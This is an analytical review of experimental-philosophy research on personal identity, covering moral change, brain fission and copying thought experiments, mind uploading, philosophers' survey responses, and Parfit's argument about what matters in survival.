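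The reply by De Freitas and colleagues counts against the claim that participants were rating overall likeness, but it doesn't show that they were judging numerical identity. Someone who says "he has lost what made him Bob" is neither reporting a likeness nor claiming that Bob has died.

### Counting the people in the story

Schwenkler and colleagues tried to ask about numerical identity without using the phrase "same person". They noticed that ordinary speakers express it by using the same name or pronoun throughout a story. For example, a speaker might say that a man was flogged as a boy for robbing an orchard, that he captured a standard in his first campaign, and that he later became a general. By using "he" each time, the speaker is committed to there being a single individual, however much that individual changed.

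They gave Tobia's story to 301 people, adding that Phineas grew up in Brooklyn, and repeated the question about Art and Bart. The direction of the change again affected the answers, which averaged 3.32 when Phineas became cruel and 2.65 when he became kind. They then asked how many people the story described, not counting Art, Bart and the doctors. They excluded 33 participants who answered three or more. Among the rest, 92% counted one person when Phineas became cruel and 93% did when he became kind.

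A second experiment, with 171 participants in the final sample, used the story about Jim's brain. The table compares its results with those of Strohminger and Nichols. Higher averages mean that participants disagreed more strongly that the patient is still Jim.

| Jim after surgery | "Still Jim" (Strohminger and Nichols) | "Still Jim" (Schwenkler and colleagues) | Counted one person |
|---|---|---|---|
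| Unchanged | 2.3 | 1.9 | 86% |
| No memories | 3.7 | 2.7 | 91% |
| No conscience | 4.8 | 3.2 | 93% |

Participants were less willing to call the patient "still Jim" when he had lost his memories or conscience, but no less likely to say there was only one person. (The difference between losing memories and losing conscience was not statistically significant in this sample.) So a proper name after "is still" is an unreliable measure of numerical identity. It is more reliable as the subject of a story, where it only identifies who the story is about.

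The counting question also has a weakness, because neither experiment included a story in which the right answer was clearly two, such as one where a twin takes Jim's place. Without such a case, it's unclear how well the question detects a belief that someone new has arrived. Some participants may have counted the named characters without thinking about persistence. Schwenkler and colleagues also asked whether the patient was born in Chicago, where Jim grew up, and nearly everyone agreed. This is weaker evidence, because De Freitas and colleagues would expect the patient to keep the body's birthplace. Still, the same participants answered both types of question, so the contrast between their answers can't be due to differences between groups.

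### Whether duties follow the judgment

Everett and colleagues looked for evidence in people's beliefs about their duties to others. A son has duties to his mother that he does not have to a stranger, and he still has them if she changes her hair or her job. Everett and colleagues reason that these duties should end if losing her conscience makes her a different individual, but remain if it only makes her unlike her former self.

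In the first study, 290 Americans each named someone close to them, called the "partner", and read that a mad scientist had swapped the partner's brain with a stranger's. In different versions of the story, both patients were then psychologically unchanged, had lost all their memories, or had lost their moral conscience. Participants said which patient, if either, was the real partner. They then learned that both patients were dying and that there was only enough medicine for one. In the second study, 288 participants instead chose which patient, if either, to take home and nurse until death, leaving the other in hospital.

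| After the swap | Study 1: neither is the partner | Study 1: save neither | Study 2: neither is the partner | Study 2: care for neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minds unchanged | 18% | 7% | 26% | 16% |
| Memories lost | 32% | 5% | 31% | 28% |
| Conscience lost | 40% | 23% | 33% | 32% |

In the first study, loss of conscience raised both the share of participants who recognised their partner in neither patient and the share who would save neither. Everett and colleagues take this as evidence that judgments about moral change are not only about similarity. They could not explain why the effect on identity judgments disappeared in the second study.

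Participants in the second study felt less duty to care for the patient with their partner's brain if that patient had lost either memories or conscience, although their identity ratings did not detectably change. People may also want to save a patient they don't consider their partner. In the first study, about a third of those who read about memory loss said neither patient was their partner, but only 5% would have saved neither.

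People can also refuse to help for reasons unrelated to identity. The patients without a conscience showed no emotion when the scientist threatened to torture people they used to love. A woman might hesitate to take such a patient home even if she fully believed he was her husband. The experiments show that people attach practical importance to moral change, which Starmans and Bloom can accept, but they don't show that participants believed their partner was gone. Everett and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot fully separate similarity from identity.

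Everett and colleagues also doubt that the two can be separated in theory. Parfit's notion of psychological connectedness includes personality and preferences as well as memories, so the more psychologically connected two people are, the more alike they are. But Tierney and colleagues point out that connectedness is not identity, because it isn't transitive. A woman may be strongly connected at eighty to herself at fifty, and at fifty to herself at twenty, but have few direct connections at eighty to herself at twenty.

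### More than one notion of self

Tierney and colleagues think the problem is more than an ambiguous phrase. In their view, people use either a notion of self based on psychological traits or one that roughly follows the living organism, depending on the practical matter they are considering.

They find support in research on memory. Patients with profound amnesia can still know what their own character is like, so the mind apparently stores a description of the self separately from memories of particular events. But an adult who remembers an event from age twelve remembers it as happening to her, however little she resembles that child. If imagining the future uses some of the same mechanisms as remembering, people can picture themselves in pain without considering whether their traits will survive, which would explain the fear in Williams's torture story.

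Unlike plain ambiguity, pluralism predicts that people will switch between criteria even when nobody uses the phrase "same person". The experiments on the exam cheat and the root canal fit that prediction. Their questions were about punishment and anxiety, and the texts about graduates had a detectable effect only on the answers about punishment.

A simpler explanation of the same result, though, is that people have one notion of identity and also think character affects what someone deserves. A cheat who has since reformed may deserve less punishment even though she is the same individual who cheated. The philosopher David Shoemaker, whose examples Tierney and colleagues use, agrees that practical concerns follow different relations but denies that these are different kinds of numerical identity. Otherwise, he argues, someone could both be and not be a certain past individual. Tierney and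 colleagues answer that the contradiction goes away when speakers say which criterion they mean, since someone can be biologically but not psychologically the same as that individual. Even if this answer fails, people could still think in terms of several kinds of identity, because ordinary concepts need not be coherent.

In *Personal Identity and Dual Character Concepts*, Knobe proposes a view between ambiguity and pluralism. People asked about a physics professor who runs experiments but ignores all evidence against her theory agree that in one sense she is a scientist, and also that ultimately she is not truly one. The same individuals accept both statements, even when they are joined in a single sentence. Knobe thinks people judge the cruel Phineas the same way, as someone who is obviously Phineas but fails to embody Phineas's core values. This also explains why the direction of a change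 matters, since a reformed Phineas can embody those values better than he did before. Similarity cannot explain this, because any change makes Phineas less like his earlier self.

### Reading a 50% result

Suppose 500 of 1,000 participants say that a man who turned cruel is not the same person. If the phrase "the same person" is merely ambiguous, this result measures how many participants took it in each sense. In that case, participants should agree when asked to count the people in the story, as they did in the experiments by Schwenkler and colleagues.

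If Tierney and colleagues are right, better wording will not produce one answer for all purposes. The 50% would depend on what participants had in mind, perhaps whether to punish the man or whether he should fear an operation. Researchers would have to ask a separate question about each concern, and might then find a definite judgment for each. On Knobe's account, all 1,000 participants might accept both answers, and the forced choice would record only which one each found more natural. Researchers could check this by letting participants accept or reject each answer separately.

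If people really disagreed about numerical identity, they would give different answers about how many people a case involves, and they would still disagree when researchers retested them. The experiments on moral change found little sign of this, but they concern a man whose body stays alive throughout and who has no rival for his identity. They don't show how people would count when the original body is gone or when two patients wake up.

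## One person becoming two

In the standard fission thought experiment, surgeons transplant each half of Anna's brain into a different body. Lena wakes with the left half and Rita with the right. Both have Anna's character and seem to remember her life.

If the right half had died on the operating table, anyone who thinks that a person goes with her mind would say that Anna woke up as Lena. By the same reasoning, if the left half had died, Anna would have woken up as Rita. The commentary *Physical time within human time* describes a patient who adds 47 and 38 in his head just before he divides, after which both successors say "85". Each continues his train of thought as well as his character. But if both halves survive, these judgments lead to a contradiction:

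1. Lena is Anna.
2. Rita is Anna.
3. Identity is transitive, and it holds in both directions, so if Lena is Anna and Anna is Rita, then Lena is Rita.
4. Therefore Lena is Rita.
5. But Lena and Rita are two people.

Hardly anyone disputes the last step. Perry (1972), in *Can the Self Divide?*, says two such patients are plainly not each other, since one is lying down while the other sits up, and they are thinking about different things.

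### Ways out of the contradiction

The philosopher Trenton Merricks lists what he considers the three most plausible options: nobody alive after the operation is Anna, exactly one of the patients is Anna, or the two together make up a single scattered person who is Anna. Each has a cost. If nobody is Anna, a double success has ended her life where a single success would have saved it. If exactly one is, something must favour Lena over Rita or the reverse, although their relations to Anna are alike unless her soul went to one of them. And a scattered person would be happy and sad at once if Lena enjoyed her recovery and Rita did not, with neither half aware of the other's mood. (Parfit accepts that neither patient is Anna but denies that this is as bad as death, because he thinks identity is not what matters in survival.)

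Robert Nozick proposed a general rule in 1981, the closest continuer theory. *Putting your money where your self is* (Woike, Collard and Hood, 2020) explains that the theory compares everyone who might be the original person by how closely they continue her. If one candidate is close enough and clearly closer than the rest, that candidate is the original. If nobody is close enough, the original person no longer exists. If the best candidates tie, Nozick thinks it most plausible that none of them is the original. He left the measure of closeness open. One person may give more weight to memory and another to the body, and Nozick held that these weightings help determine who each of them is. Two people could therefore give different answers about the same operation and both be right.

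On Nozick's theory, whether Lena is Anna depends on what happens to Rita. A surgeon who dropped the right half of the brain would save Anna's life, even though he had done nothing to the left half. Many philosophers find this hard to accept, because whether Lena is Anna seems to depend only on Lena and Anna. Slors (2004), in *The Closest Continuer View Revisited*, classes the theory as externalist and defends it as an answer to a problem that internalist theories cannot solve.

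The American philosopher David Lewis instead held that there were two patients from the start. He thought of a person as a long series of brief stages, much as a road is a series of stretches. Lena and Rita share every stage before the operation, as two roads can share a stretch before they fork, and "Anna" was a name for both of them. The lecture notes *Survival and Identity* explain how this preserves the transitivity of identity. Lewis called the relation between the stages of one person the I-relation, which isn't identity and need not be transitive. Lena's and Rita's stages after the operation are all I-related to the shared stages, but Lena's are not I-related to Rita's. The shared stages are not a third person, because a person is a complete series and they are only part of two longer ones.

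Lewis's theory makes the number of people who signed the consent form depend on what the surgeons did afterwards. Lewis can soften this by counting people by identity at a time. Two people who share a stage at a given time are identical at that time, so a nurse who counts this way will find one patient in the bed. Lewis can therefore accept that Lena and Rita were both there all along without giving up the logic of identity. An ordinary person who says that both patients are Anna might mean something similar, or might be contradicting herself.

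### One man hugs two people

Weaver and Turri (2018), in *Personal identity and persisting as many*, gave people a story in which a machine copies a man named Derek and sends him to two planets at the same moment. One copy hugs Derek's mother on Mars and the other hugs his wife on Venus. De Freitas and Rips (2024), in *Is Personal Identity Intransitive?*, report that 70% of the participants chose the answer that Derek hugged both his wife and his mother. The other options were that he hugged only his wife, that he hugged only his mother, and that someone else hugged them both.

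Weaver and Turri concluded that ordinary judgments do not follow the rule that one person can be in only one place at a time. An earlier experiment by Rips found the same pattern for objects, with as many as half the participants saying that both pieces of a split iceberg were the original iceberg.

But a participant who says Derek is in both places contradicts herself by violating transitivity only if she also thinks the man on Mars is not the man on Venus, and none of the four answers covered that. She might picture one Derek with two bodies. Or she might be using "Derek" for anyone with Derek's body, mind and past, as people do when they say there are now two Dereks.

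### Dividing money and leaving an inheritance

Woike and colleagues made the two successors unequal. Their 1,525 American participants imagined an accident in hyperspace, after which two people, A and B, would arrive in their place. The researchers divided five things between A and B: the participant's body and appearance, personality and psychology, memory and knowledge, friends, and possessions. Whatever a successor did not inherit came from a random person of the same age and gender. Each participant saw one of the 32 possible divisions.

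In the first study, 704 people divided $100,000 of compensation between A and B before the split. They gave more to a successor who had their psychology or their memories, and the two effects were about equally strong. The body, friends and possessions had no detectable effect. The most common choice was to divide the money equally. When one successor had the memories and the other had the psychology, more than half the participants divided it roughly equally.

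How people split money is a poor measure of identity, though De Freitas and Rips describe the even splits as seeming violations of transitivity. Woike and colleagues cite a review of experiments in which over a quarter of non-students split money equally with a stranger. In explaining their choices, 87 participants said they were trying to make up for losses, for instance by giving more to whoever had lost the possessions. Someone who thinks neither successor is her also has no selfish reason to prefer one.

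The second study removed the option of sharing by making its 821 participants name either A or B as the only heir to an estate that nobody could divide or sell. The odds ratios below compare the odds of naming a successor with a given feature to the odds of naming one without it. A ratio of 1 means the feature made no difference.

| Feature the successor inherits | Odds ratio |
|---|---|
| Memory and knowledge | 9.5 |
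| Personality and psychology | 3.7 |
| Body and appearance | 1.6 |
| Friends | 1.5 |
| Possessions | 1.2 (not significant) |

On these figures, memory weighs about as much as the other four features together. If A had only the participant's memories and B had only the other four, the model would predict a nearly even vote.

Participants in both studies also rated statements such as "You are person A after the incident" from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". On average, they identified to some degree with one successor and not with the other. Woike and colleagues give no percentage in the article for those who identified with both, but describe them as "Not most, but still numerous" and interpret their answers as violations of transitivity. Average ratings for "You are two people after the incident" were near the middle of the scale, but in the first study opinion was split, with some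 participants agreeing strongly and more disagreeing strongly.

The correlations in the second study make it doubtful that participants who agreed with this statement meant that they would be both A and B. Someone who believes that she will be both should also believe that she will survive. But the more strongly participants agreed that they would be two people, the less they tended to agree that they would survive (−0.15) or be the same person as before (−0.27), and the more they agreed that they would not exist (0.26). These correlations are small, but all three have the opposite sign from what one would expect if participants believed they would survive as both people. Some participants probably meant that they would be gone and two other people would take their place.

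### When one successor has the better claim

De Freitas and Rips suspected that people say "both" only when they have no reason to favour one successor over the other. In their first experiment, 350 participants imagined that scientists make a perfect copy of them. In some versions the original stays alive, and in others the scientists kill it just before the copy wakes. They then answered "who do you believe is you?" by choosing the original, the copy, neither or both. When the original stayed alive and the story described the copy only from the outside, 87% chose the original and 13% chose both.

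Other participants read that waking as the copy feels like being you, but as though you had switched bodies. Across the versions with a living and a dead original, this description raised the share choosing the copy from 6% to 33% and the share choosing both from 13% to 25%. De Freitas and Rips see this as evidence for transitivity, because people moved from one individual to the other when the copy's claim grew stronger. It is also a large framing effect, because a perfect copy would wake with those feelings whether or not the story mentioned them. The share of people whose answer excluded the copy fell from 81% to 42%, so the answers of at least 39% of people depend on whether the story describes the copy's experience. The description also uses "you" for the copy, which comes close to giving participants the answer.

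A later experiment with 269 participants used Derek again. This time he arrives at both a friend's house and a relative's house, and his own house is empty. No original remains, and nothing distinguishes the two arrivals. Of the participants asked "who is Derek", 62% chose both.

| Case | Alive at the end | Chose "both" |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists copy you and leave the original alive | Original and copy | 13% |
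| Scientists copy you and kill the original | Copy | 13% |
| The same, with the copy's experience described | Copy | 32% |
| A machine sends Derek to two houses | Two copies | 62% |
| A machine sends Derek to two planets (Weaver and Turri) | Two copies | 70% |

The two cases in which the original is dead cannot show much about transitivity because, as De Freitas and Rips acknowledge, "both" may mean "I was the original and now I am the copy". Anyone who thinks people survive teletransportation could say that without contradiction.

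Most of the disagreement between the studies is the gap between 13% and the majorities at the bottom of the table. Weaver and Turri gave participants no reason to prefer one Derek, whereas a living original has an obvious advantage over a copy. The switch from Derek to "you" is unlikely to be the cause, because when De Freitas and Rips retold the story of the two houses with the participant as the traveller, agreement with "I exist at both houses at the same time" still averaged 71 out of 100. The labels may matter, though, because the answers to "who do you believe is you?" in the copying experiment included "The original you" and "the copy", which already call one candidate "you".

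Participants followed Nozick's rule when one candidate was clearly the closest continuation of the original person, but not when two candidates tied. Nozick thought that in a tie neither candidate was the original. Weaver and Turri gave participants that option, but 70% said that Derek hugged both women.

Another experiment tested whether people go back to the original when it becomes available again. The 176 participants first read that the scientists had killed the original, and then that the scientists had revived it. At first, 56 participants (32%) identified with the copy. After the revival, 19 of them still did, 13 switched to the original, 23 switched to both and one switched to neither. A strict rule that each person can have only one successor predicts the 13 switches to the original but not the 23 switches to both. De Freitas and Rips admit that those 23 responses fit an intransitive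 concept better.

### Practical stakes and imagined perspectives

De Freitas and Rips also thought that people might say "both" without considering what that would commit them to. So half of the participants in the experiment with Derek read that the two arrivals come home that evening, and answered the question "who can get into bed with Derek's wife?" Of these, 57% chose both, compared with 62% for the question about who Derek is.

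De Freitas and Rips report this as a significant drop (p = .03), but it is weak evidence that practical stakes make people more consistent. Directly comparing 62% of 138 people with 57% of 131 gives a p-value of about 0.4, so chance alone would often produce such a gap. Their p-value comes from a model that compares the odds of "both" with the odds of one other answer, so it may reflect a change in an answer that few people chose. "Both" also remained the most popular answer to each question. People may share out other privileges just as readily. De Freitas and Rips describe a study by Protzko and colleagues (2023) in which participants read about two women whose brains surgeons had swapped. When asked whether the gym membership that one of the women had paid for now went with her mind or her body, most participants answered "both".

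In the last experiment, De Freitas and Rips asked 103 people to imagine experiencing both houses at once and then choose the picture that best matched what they had managed to imagine. Only 26% chose the picture of two consciousnesses. Another 30% pictured one consciousness watching the scenes side by side, 24% pictured it flipping between them, and 19% pictured the scenes superimposed. De Freitas and Rips infer that people cannot represent themselves as two individuals, even if they say they would be both.

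But someone who accepts double survival has no reason to expect to see both rooms at once. Lena would see only her own room and Rita only hers, so nobody would have the experience that participants tried to imagine. About half of the participants pictured the two scenes side by side or superimposed. They were imagining one mind that sees both places, as a scattered person with a single consciousness might. That is consistent with transitivity, but in the story the two arrivals have separate minds. What people can picture does not appear to determine what they say, since participants who pictured two consciousnesses agreed less that they existed at both houses (71 out of 100) than the others did (80 to 82).

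### What "both are her" expresses

Some participants may have answered "both" because they refused to choose. In the inheritance study, participants who found the decision harder tended to identify more with their less favoured successor (a correlation of 0.32). But refusal to choose probably does not explain the majorities for "both", because the participants who read about the two houses could have answered "I am not sure", and most did not.

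Schwenkler and colleagues describe a looser sense of "the same person" that means likeness, but this does not explain participants' answers either. A man who merely resembles Derek has no right to share a bed with Derek's wife, yet 57% of participants said that both arrivals can (although some may have taken "can" to mean only that nothing would stop the arrivals).

The rest of the evidence fits poorly with a belief that one individual is identical with each of two people, though that belief would explain the majorities. A copy made while the original is alive has as much of the original's mind as Lena has of Anna's. If people thought this was enough for identity, far more than 13% should have chosen both when the original stayed alive.

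De Freitas and Rips suggest that people who answer "both" recognise that each successor would qualify as the original if the other were absent. This explanation fits best because it accounts for the fall in "both" answers when one successor has a better claim, and for people's willingness to let both successors take over the original's privileges. On this reading, "both are her" means that each is a full successor to her place in life, which is a looser claim than identity. De Freitas and Rips cite a study in which some participants similarly understood "Theseus's ship" as a description that could fit more than one ship.

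Some participants may still believe in double identity, since 13% answered "both" even with the original alive. Neither Woike and colleagues nor De Freitas and Rips asked whether the two successors are the same person as each other, a question that would identify these participants. Anyone who says that Lena is Anna, Rita is Anna, and Lena is not Rita has either contradicted herself or used "is" in the looser sense. Asking her how many people there were before the operation would show whether she agrees with Lewis.

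## Teleportation and mind uploading

In fission, two successors each have a claim to be the original person. Teletransportation and the usual forms of mind uploading leave only one candidate, but it is open to doubt whether that candidate, who consists of entirely different material, is the person who went in.

### Ways to upload a mind

In *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, Wiley and Koene (2016) compare the two procedures that enthusiasts discuss most. In destructive scan-and-copy, technicians preserve the brain chemically or by cooling it to a glass-like state, cut it into sections, scan them, and use the data to build an emulation. In gradual replacement, microscopic devices replace the neurons a few at a time, each doing what its neuron did, until no biological brain is left. A third procedure, non-destructive copying, produces an emulation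 and leaves the brain unharmed.

| Procedure | Original brain | Material of the successor | Candidates afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teletransportation | Destroyed in one go | New biological matter | One |
| Destructive scan-and-copy | Destroyed in one go | Computer hardware | One |
| Gradual replacement | Replaced bit by bit | Artificial neurons | One |
| Non-destructive copying | Unharmed | Computer hardware | Two or more |

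Non-destructive copying is a form of fission and raises the same problem about identity. A post on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics compares uploading to the splitting of an early embryo into identical twins, which happens in about 1 in 200 cases.

Some critics use the possibility of a duplicate to argue against destructive scan-and-copy. If an emulation is plainly somebody else while the original is alive, they argue, killing the original can't turn the emulation into her. Wiley and Koene reply that gradual replacement need not be destructive either, since a surgeon could keep every neuron she removes and reassemble them. The mere possibility of a duplicate therefore can't show that gradual replacement is safer. Anyone who accepts Nozick's closest continuer theory will also deny the critics' premise, because on that theory removing a rival can determine whether the emulation is the original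 person.

### Whether speed matters

Many people trust gradual replacement and think scan-and-copy would produce "just a copy". Wiley and Koene argue that this combination is a fallacy. They assume that both procedures work perfectly and yield exactly the same artificial brain, down to the last atom. They then introduce an intermediate procedure, instantaneous replacement, in which devices learn the behaviour of every neuron and all take over at the flip of a switch. The argument has three steps:

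1. Scan-and-copy and instantaneous replacement turn the same brain into the same product. The new brain is inside the old skull in one case and somewhere else in the other, and location shouldn't decide whether a person survives.
2. Instantaneous and gradual replacement differ only in speed. The devices could take over in ten years, an hour or a second, and there seems to be no speed at which survival turns into death.
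3. Scan-and-copy and gradual replacement must therefore have the same result.

*You Survive Teletransportation* similarly argues that, because bodies replace their atoms all the time, ordinary survival differs from teletransportation only in how fast the atoms are replaced.

Both arguments establish at most a conditional. Someone who is certain that scan-and-copy kills can accept every step of Wiley and Koene's argument and conclude that gradual replacement kills too. *You Survive Teletransportation* concludes that people survive teletransportation if they survive ordinary life, and adds that this may leave them with little reason to care about survival.

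The second step is the weakest. A device that replaces one neuron joins a brain that is still working, but if devices replace all the neurons at once, no working brain is left for them to join. A shipowner who changes one plank a year still has her old ship, but if she burns it and builds another from the plans, she has a new one. Someone who thinks brains persist in the same way has a reason to care how quickly the neurons are replaced. The reply that both procedures produce exactly similar brains doesn't remove that reason, because exact similarity is only qualitative identity, not numerical identity.

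The lack of a sharp threshold also doesn't prove that speed is irrelevant. Some men are bald and others aren't, even though no single hair makes the difference. But the objector has to accept either that at some speeds there is no fact about who wakes up, or that there is a hidden cut-off. Williams thought the first option was no use to a person awaiting torture. The argument works best against people who think survival requires only psychological continuity, since they have no reason to care how quickly the neurons are replaced.

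### What philosophers answered

In October and November 2020, PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical research, emailed a survey to 7,685 academic philosophers, and 1,785 (23%) completed it. Those invited were faculty in six English-speaking countries and philosophers elsewhere who had published in English. Everyone received the teletransporter question. A random sixth of respondents received the uploading question, and the others could choose to answer it.

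| Question | Answers counted | Survival | Death | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teletransporter (new matter) | About 1,575 | 35.2% | 40.1% | 24.8% |
| Mind uploading (brain replaced by digital emulation) | About 1,015 | 27.5% | 54.2% | 18.4% |

The percentages for "survival" and "death" combine people who accept an answer with people who only lean toward it. They leave out anyone who skipped the question or didn't feel familiar enough with it. "Other" includes philosophers who were agnostic, who found the question too unclear, or who thought there was no fact of the matter. Parfit holds this last view about the middle cases in his series of operations. At most about a quarter of respondents can have said there was no fact of the matter about the teletransporter.

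The table gives the full text of each question. *Who Are You?*, a blog post about an earlier round of the survey, notes how little detail the teletransporter question gave. The uploading question does not specify whether the replacement is gradual or sudden, so a philosopher who thinks a person would survive only gradual replacement could answer either way, depending on which she pictured.

The survey also asked about theories of personal identity. The psychological view got 43.7%, the biological view 19.1%, and the further-fact view, on which identity involves something beyond body and mind, 14.9%. At least 150 philosophers favoured the psychological view without favouring survival in teletransportation, since 705 favoured the first and only 555 the second. This is surprising because teletransportation preserves the whole psychological chain. These philosophers may have been inconsistent,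 or they may think that psychological continuity counts only if the original brain sustains it.

The organisers checked whether the order of the two questions affected people's answers, since seeing the theoretical question first might have pushed people toward a matching answer about the teletransporter. They found no order effects between the two questions that survived correction for multiple comparisons, although they found a strong one between two trolley problems.

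### Whether they changed their minds

PhilPapers also asked the teletransporter question in 2009, when more respondents chose "survival" than "death". "Death" led in 2020, but the two results are not directly comparable because the 2020 survey covered many more departments and counted answers differently. The like-for-like figures below count only people who chose a single answer, and put those who skipped the question under "other".

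| Group | Year | Survival | Death | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparable departments | 2009 | 36.2% | 31.1% | 32.7% |
| Comparable departments | 2020 | 36.0% | 34.3% | 29.7% |
| Same people | 2009 | 39.5% | 32.9% | 27.6% |
| Same people | 2020 | 35.9% | 33.8% | 30.3% |

"Survival" was still slightly ahead in comparable departments in 2020. Support for it fell by 3.6 percentage points among the philosophers who answered both times.

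The organisers take the small shifts across the survey as support for the common impression that philosophers seldom change their views, but the totals from a retest can't establish this. At least 3.6% of these philosophers must have changed their answer about the teletransporter, but the totals could be the same even if all of them had. The 2009 survey did not ask about uploading, so answers to that question can't be compared.

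### Why uploading gets fewer survival verdicts

The gap also appears in the random sixth, so it doesn't depend on the people who chose to answer the uploading question, who might have been unusual. In the random sixth, 24.7% answered "survival" and 51.7% "death", with those who skipped the question or didn't know the issue included in the total. On the same basis, 31.1% answered "survival" and 35.4% "death" for the teletransporter. At least 16% of respondents would therefore answer "death" for uploading but not for teletransportation, give or take about six points because the random sixth contained only about 300 people.

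In *Personal Identity and Uploading*, Walker divides objections to uploading into those about the computer and those about personal identity, and argues that the identity problems are no harder than those of bodily transfer. *Replication Ethics* (2017) makes the same distinction. An emulation may not be conscious if consciousness depends on what a brain is made of as well as how it works, and even a conscious emulation may not be the person whose brain it copies.

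Teletransportation raises doubts about copying but not about digital consciousness, because the traveller on Mars has a living human brain. Doubts about copying can therefore explain why both procedures get so many "death" verdicts, but not why uploading gets more. Doubt about digital consciousness is the obvious candidate for explaining the gap, since it applies only to uploading. Only 39.2% of the philosophers who answered a question about other minds accepted or leaned toward the view that some future AI systems will be conscious, and 26.8% rejected it or leaned against it.

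In the survey, answers about uploading correlated strongly with answers about the teletransporter (0.65), as one would expect if doubts about copying affect both. Belief in survival after uploading also correlated with the psychological view (0.36) and with willingness to attribute consciousness to AI systems (0.36).

This last correlation might exist only because people who are open to conscious machines are also more relaxed about copying. A partial correlation can test that by estimating how closely two answers go together among people who agree on a third. If x is the correlation between believing in AI consciousness and believing in survival by teletransporter, the partial correlation is

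(0.36 − 0.65x) / √((1 − 0.65²)(1 − x²)).

The organisers' list of the strongest correlations stops at 0.35 and doesn't include x. If x is no higher than that, the partial correlation is at least about 0.19. Among philosophers who agree about the teletransporter, those more open to conscious AI would still be somewhat more likely to think people survive uploading. This estimate is rough because different subsets of philosophers answered each pair of questions, and it doesn't show that views about consciousness caused the answers. A better test would stipulate that the emulation is conscious and then ask whether it is the same person.

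The biological view, which holds that a person is a living organism, probably contributes little to the gap between intuitions about teleportation and uploading. Someone who holds this view has a reason to reject uploading, but nearly as good a reason to reject teleportation, which destroys the organism and builds another.

### What other people think

There appear to be no representative data on whether the public thinks people survive uploading. Thornton, Lang and colleagues (2024), in *Our Futures in Mind Uploading*, call the public an understudied audience and count only two earlier published studies of attitudes to uploading. Both investigated what predicts approval of uploading, not beliefs about survival.

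The stories in approval studies can also state whether the person survives. In *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?*, a researcher injects himself with tiny robots that replace his nerve cells one by one. The robots copy his brain's functions to a computer, his body collapses, and "he then wakes up inside the computer". Participants who accept the story therefore accept that he survives. The procedure also combines gradual replacement with copying, so researchers couldn't separate participants' reactions to the two even if the ending were left open.

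Thornton and colleagues came closer to asking about survival. They built a website called "Afterlives", which used clips from the television series *Upload* and the video game *Soma* to tell the stories of two uploaded men. The 128 participants, recruited through the online panel Prolific, spent an average of 71 minutes on it. Most wanted to remain an original, but 28% would also accept surviving as a copy. Most were noticeably worried that an upload would not truly be them. Only a minority would regard the new existence as a direct continuation of their previous self, and the most popular description of it was a new chapter in their life.

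These answers don't show that people thought uploading would kill them. A new chapter in someone's life is still part of that life, so people who chose this description may have thought they would survive but be very different. The worry about not truly being oneself is ambiguous in the same way as "not the same person". The clips may also have influenced the answers, and the study had no control group with which to measure that effect.

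Thornton and colleagues found that 38% of participants would upload if their body were dying, compared with just over a quarter of the 82 people in a 2020 online survey. They see this as part of a rise in favourable attitudes, but both samples were small and the difference could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.08). The earlier group also had not been through the website.

Willingness to upload is a poor guide to beliefs about survival. A dying woman might try it even if she thought it would probably fail, and another might refuse because she expected to survive as an emulation and feared being mistreated. Participants in the "Afterlives" study ranked mental abuse or torture as their greatest worry about uploading, ahead of being just a copy or clone. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), a survey of people who work on preserving bodies or brains for future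 revival, notes that such dangers may be more worrying to someone who thinks the emulation would be her.

The closest evidence on how laypeople view destructive copying comes from De Freitas and Rips's revival experiment, in which 32% of participants identified with the copy while the original was dead. A similar share of philosophers favoured the view that a person survives the teletransporter, but the similarity may be a coincidence because the two groups answered different questions.

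Uploading a volunteer and asking the emulation whether the volunteer had survived would not settle the matter either. One of the biostasis practitioners observed that a faithful emulation of someone enthusiastic about surviving this way would still express enthusiasm. It would do so whether or not the volunteer had survived.

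## Caring about a future self and being that self

A volunteer for uploading could believe that the emulation would not be her and still care deeply about what happened to it. Identity and concern rarely separate in ordinary life, because a woman saves for her own future, expects to feel her own pains and has to pay her own debts. They can separate in unusual cases. Suppose Anna owes a bank $2,000 when surgeons divide her brain between Lena and Rita. Beforehand, Anna may wonder whether to care about Lena's welfare in the special way she cares about her own (prudential concern), and whether to expect to feel Lena's headaches (anticipation). Afterwards, there are questions about whether Lena owes the bank money (obligation) and whether she owns Anna's house (ownership). None of these questions is the same as whether Lena is Anna, since an heir, for example, can own a dead woman's house without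 being her.

### Parfit's argument from fission

Parfit used fission to argue that identity is not what matters in survival:

1. Anna's relation to Lena contains everything that matters in ordinary survival. It would have been enough for survival if Rita had died, and Rita's recovery takes nothing away from it. The same is true of Anna's relation to Rita.
2. Anna can't be both patients, or one rather than the other, so she is neither.
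3. Everything that matters in ordinary survival can therefore be present without identity, so identity is not what matters.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Parfit thinks that what matters is psychological continuity with any reliable cause. On this view, Anna ceases to exist, but this is as good for her as surviving, or even better, and it would be irrational for her to prefer ordinary survival. A traveller can therefore decide whether to enter the teletransporter without first working out whether the replica will be her.

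One objection to the first premise is that Rita's recovery does take something away. Anna planned for one person with one job and one marriage, and Lena now has a rival for both. A defender of Parfit can reply that losing a job and a husband to a rival is bad, but not nearly as bad as dying. The philosopher Kathleen Wilkes had a more basic doubt, that people know too little about what would happen in such an operation for their judgments about it to be strong evidence for or against a theory. Surgeons could not, for instance, divide the lower brain without damaging the functions of the upper brain.

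Lewis would reject the second premise. If Lena and Rita were both there all along, each of them survives the operation, so fission is no longer a case of having what matters without identity.

The conclusion also goes further than a single case allows. Fission shows at most that identity isn't necessary for what matters. Anna could reasonably care about identity on every ordinary day and make an exception for the day she divides. To rule this out, Parfit must also claim that something as important as survival cannot depend on how another patient's operation goes. But some important things do depend on rivals, such as whether a candidate has won an election, which depends on how many votes the others got.

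Surveys can show whether people's concern for a future self actually follows their judgments of identity, but they cannot refute Parfit's conclusion, which is about what it is rational to care about.

### Felt connectedness and patience

Hardly anyone doubts that she will still be numerically the same person when she is a year older. If concern for a future self depended on identity alone, people should care equally about themselves at every age. Parfit thought it could be rational to care less about a distant future self, because fewer of one's present hopes, plans and ideals will survive that long.

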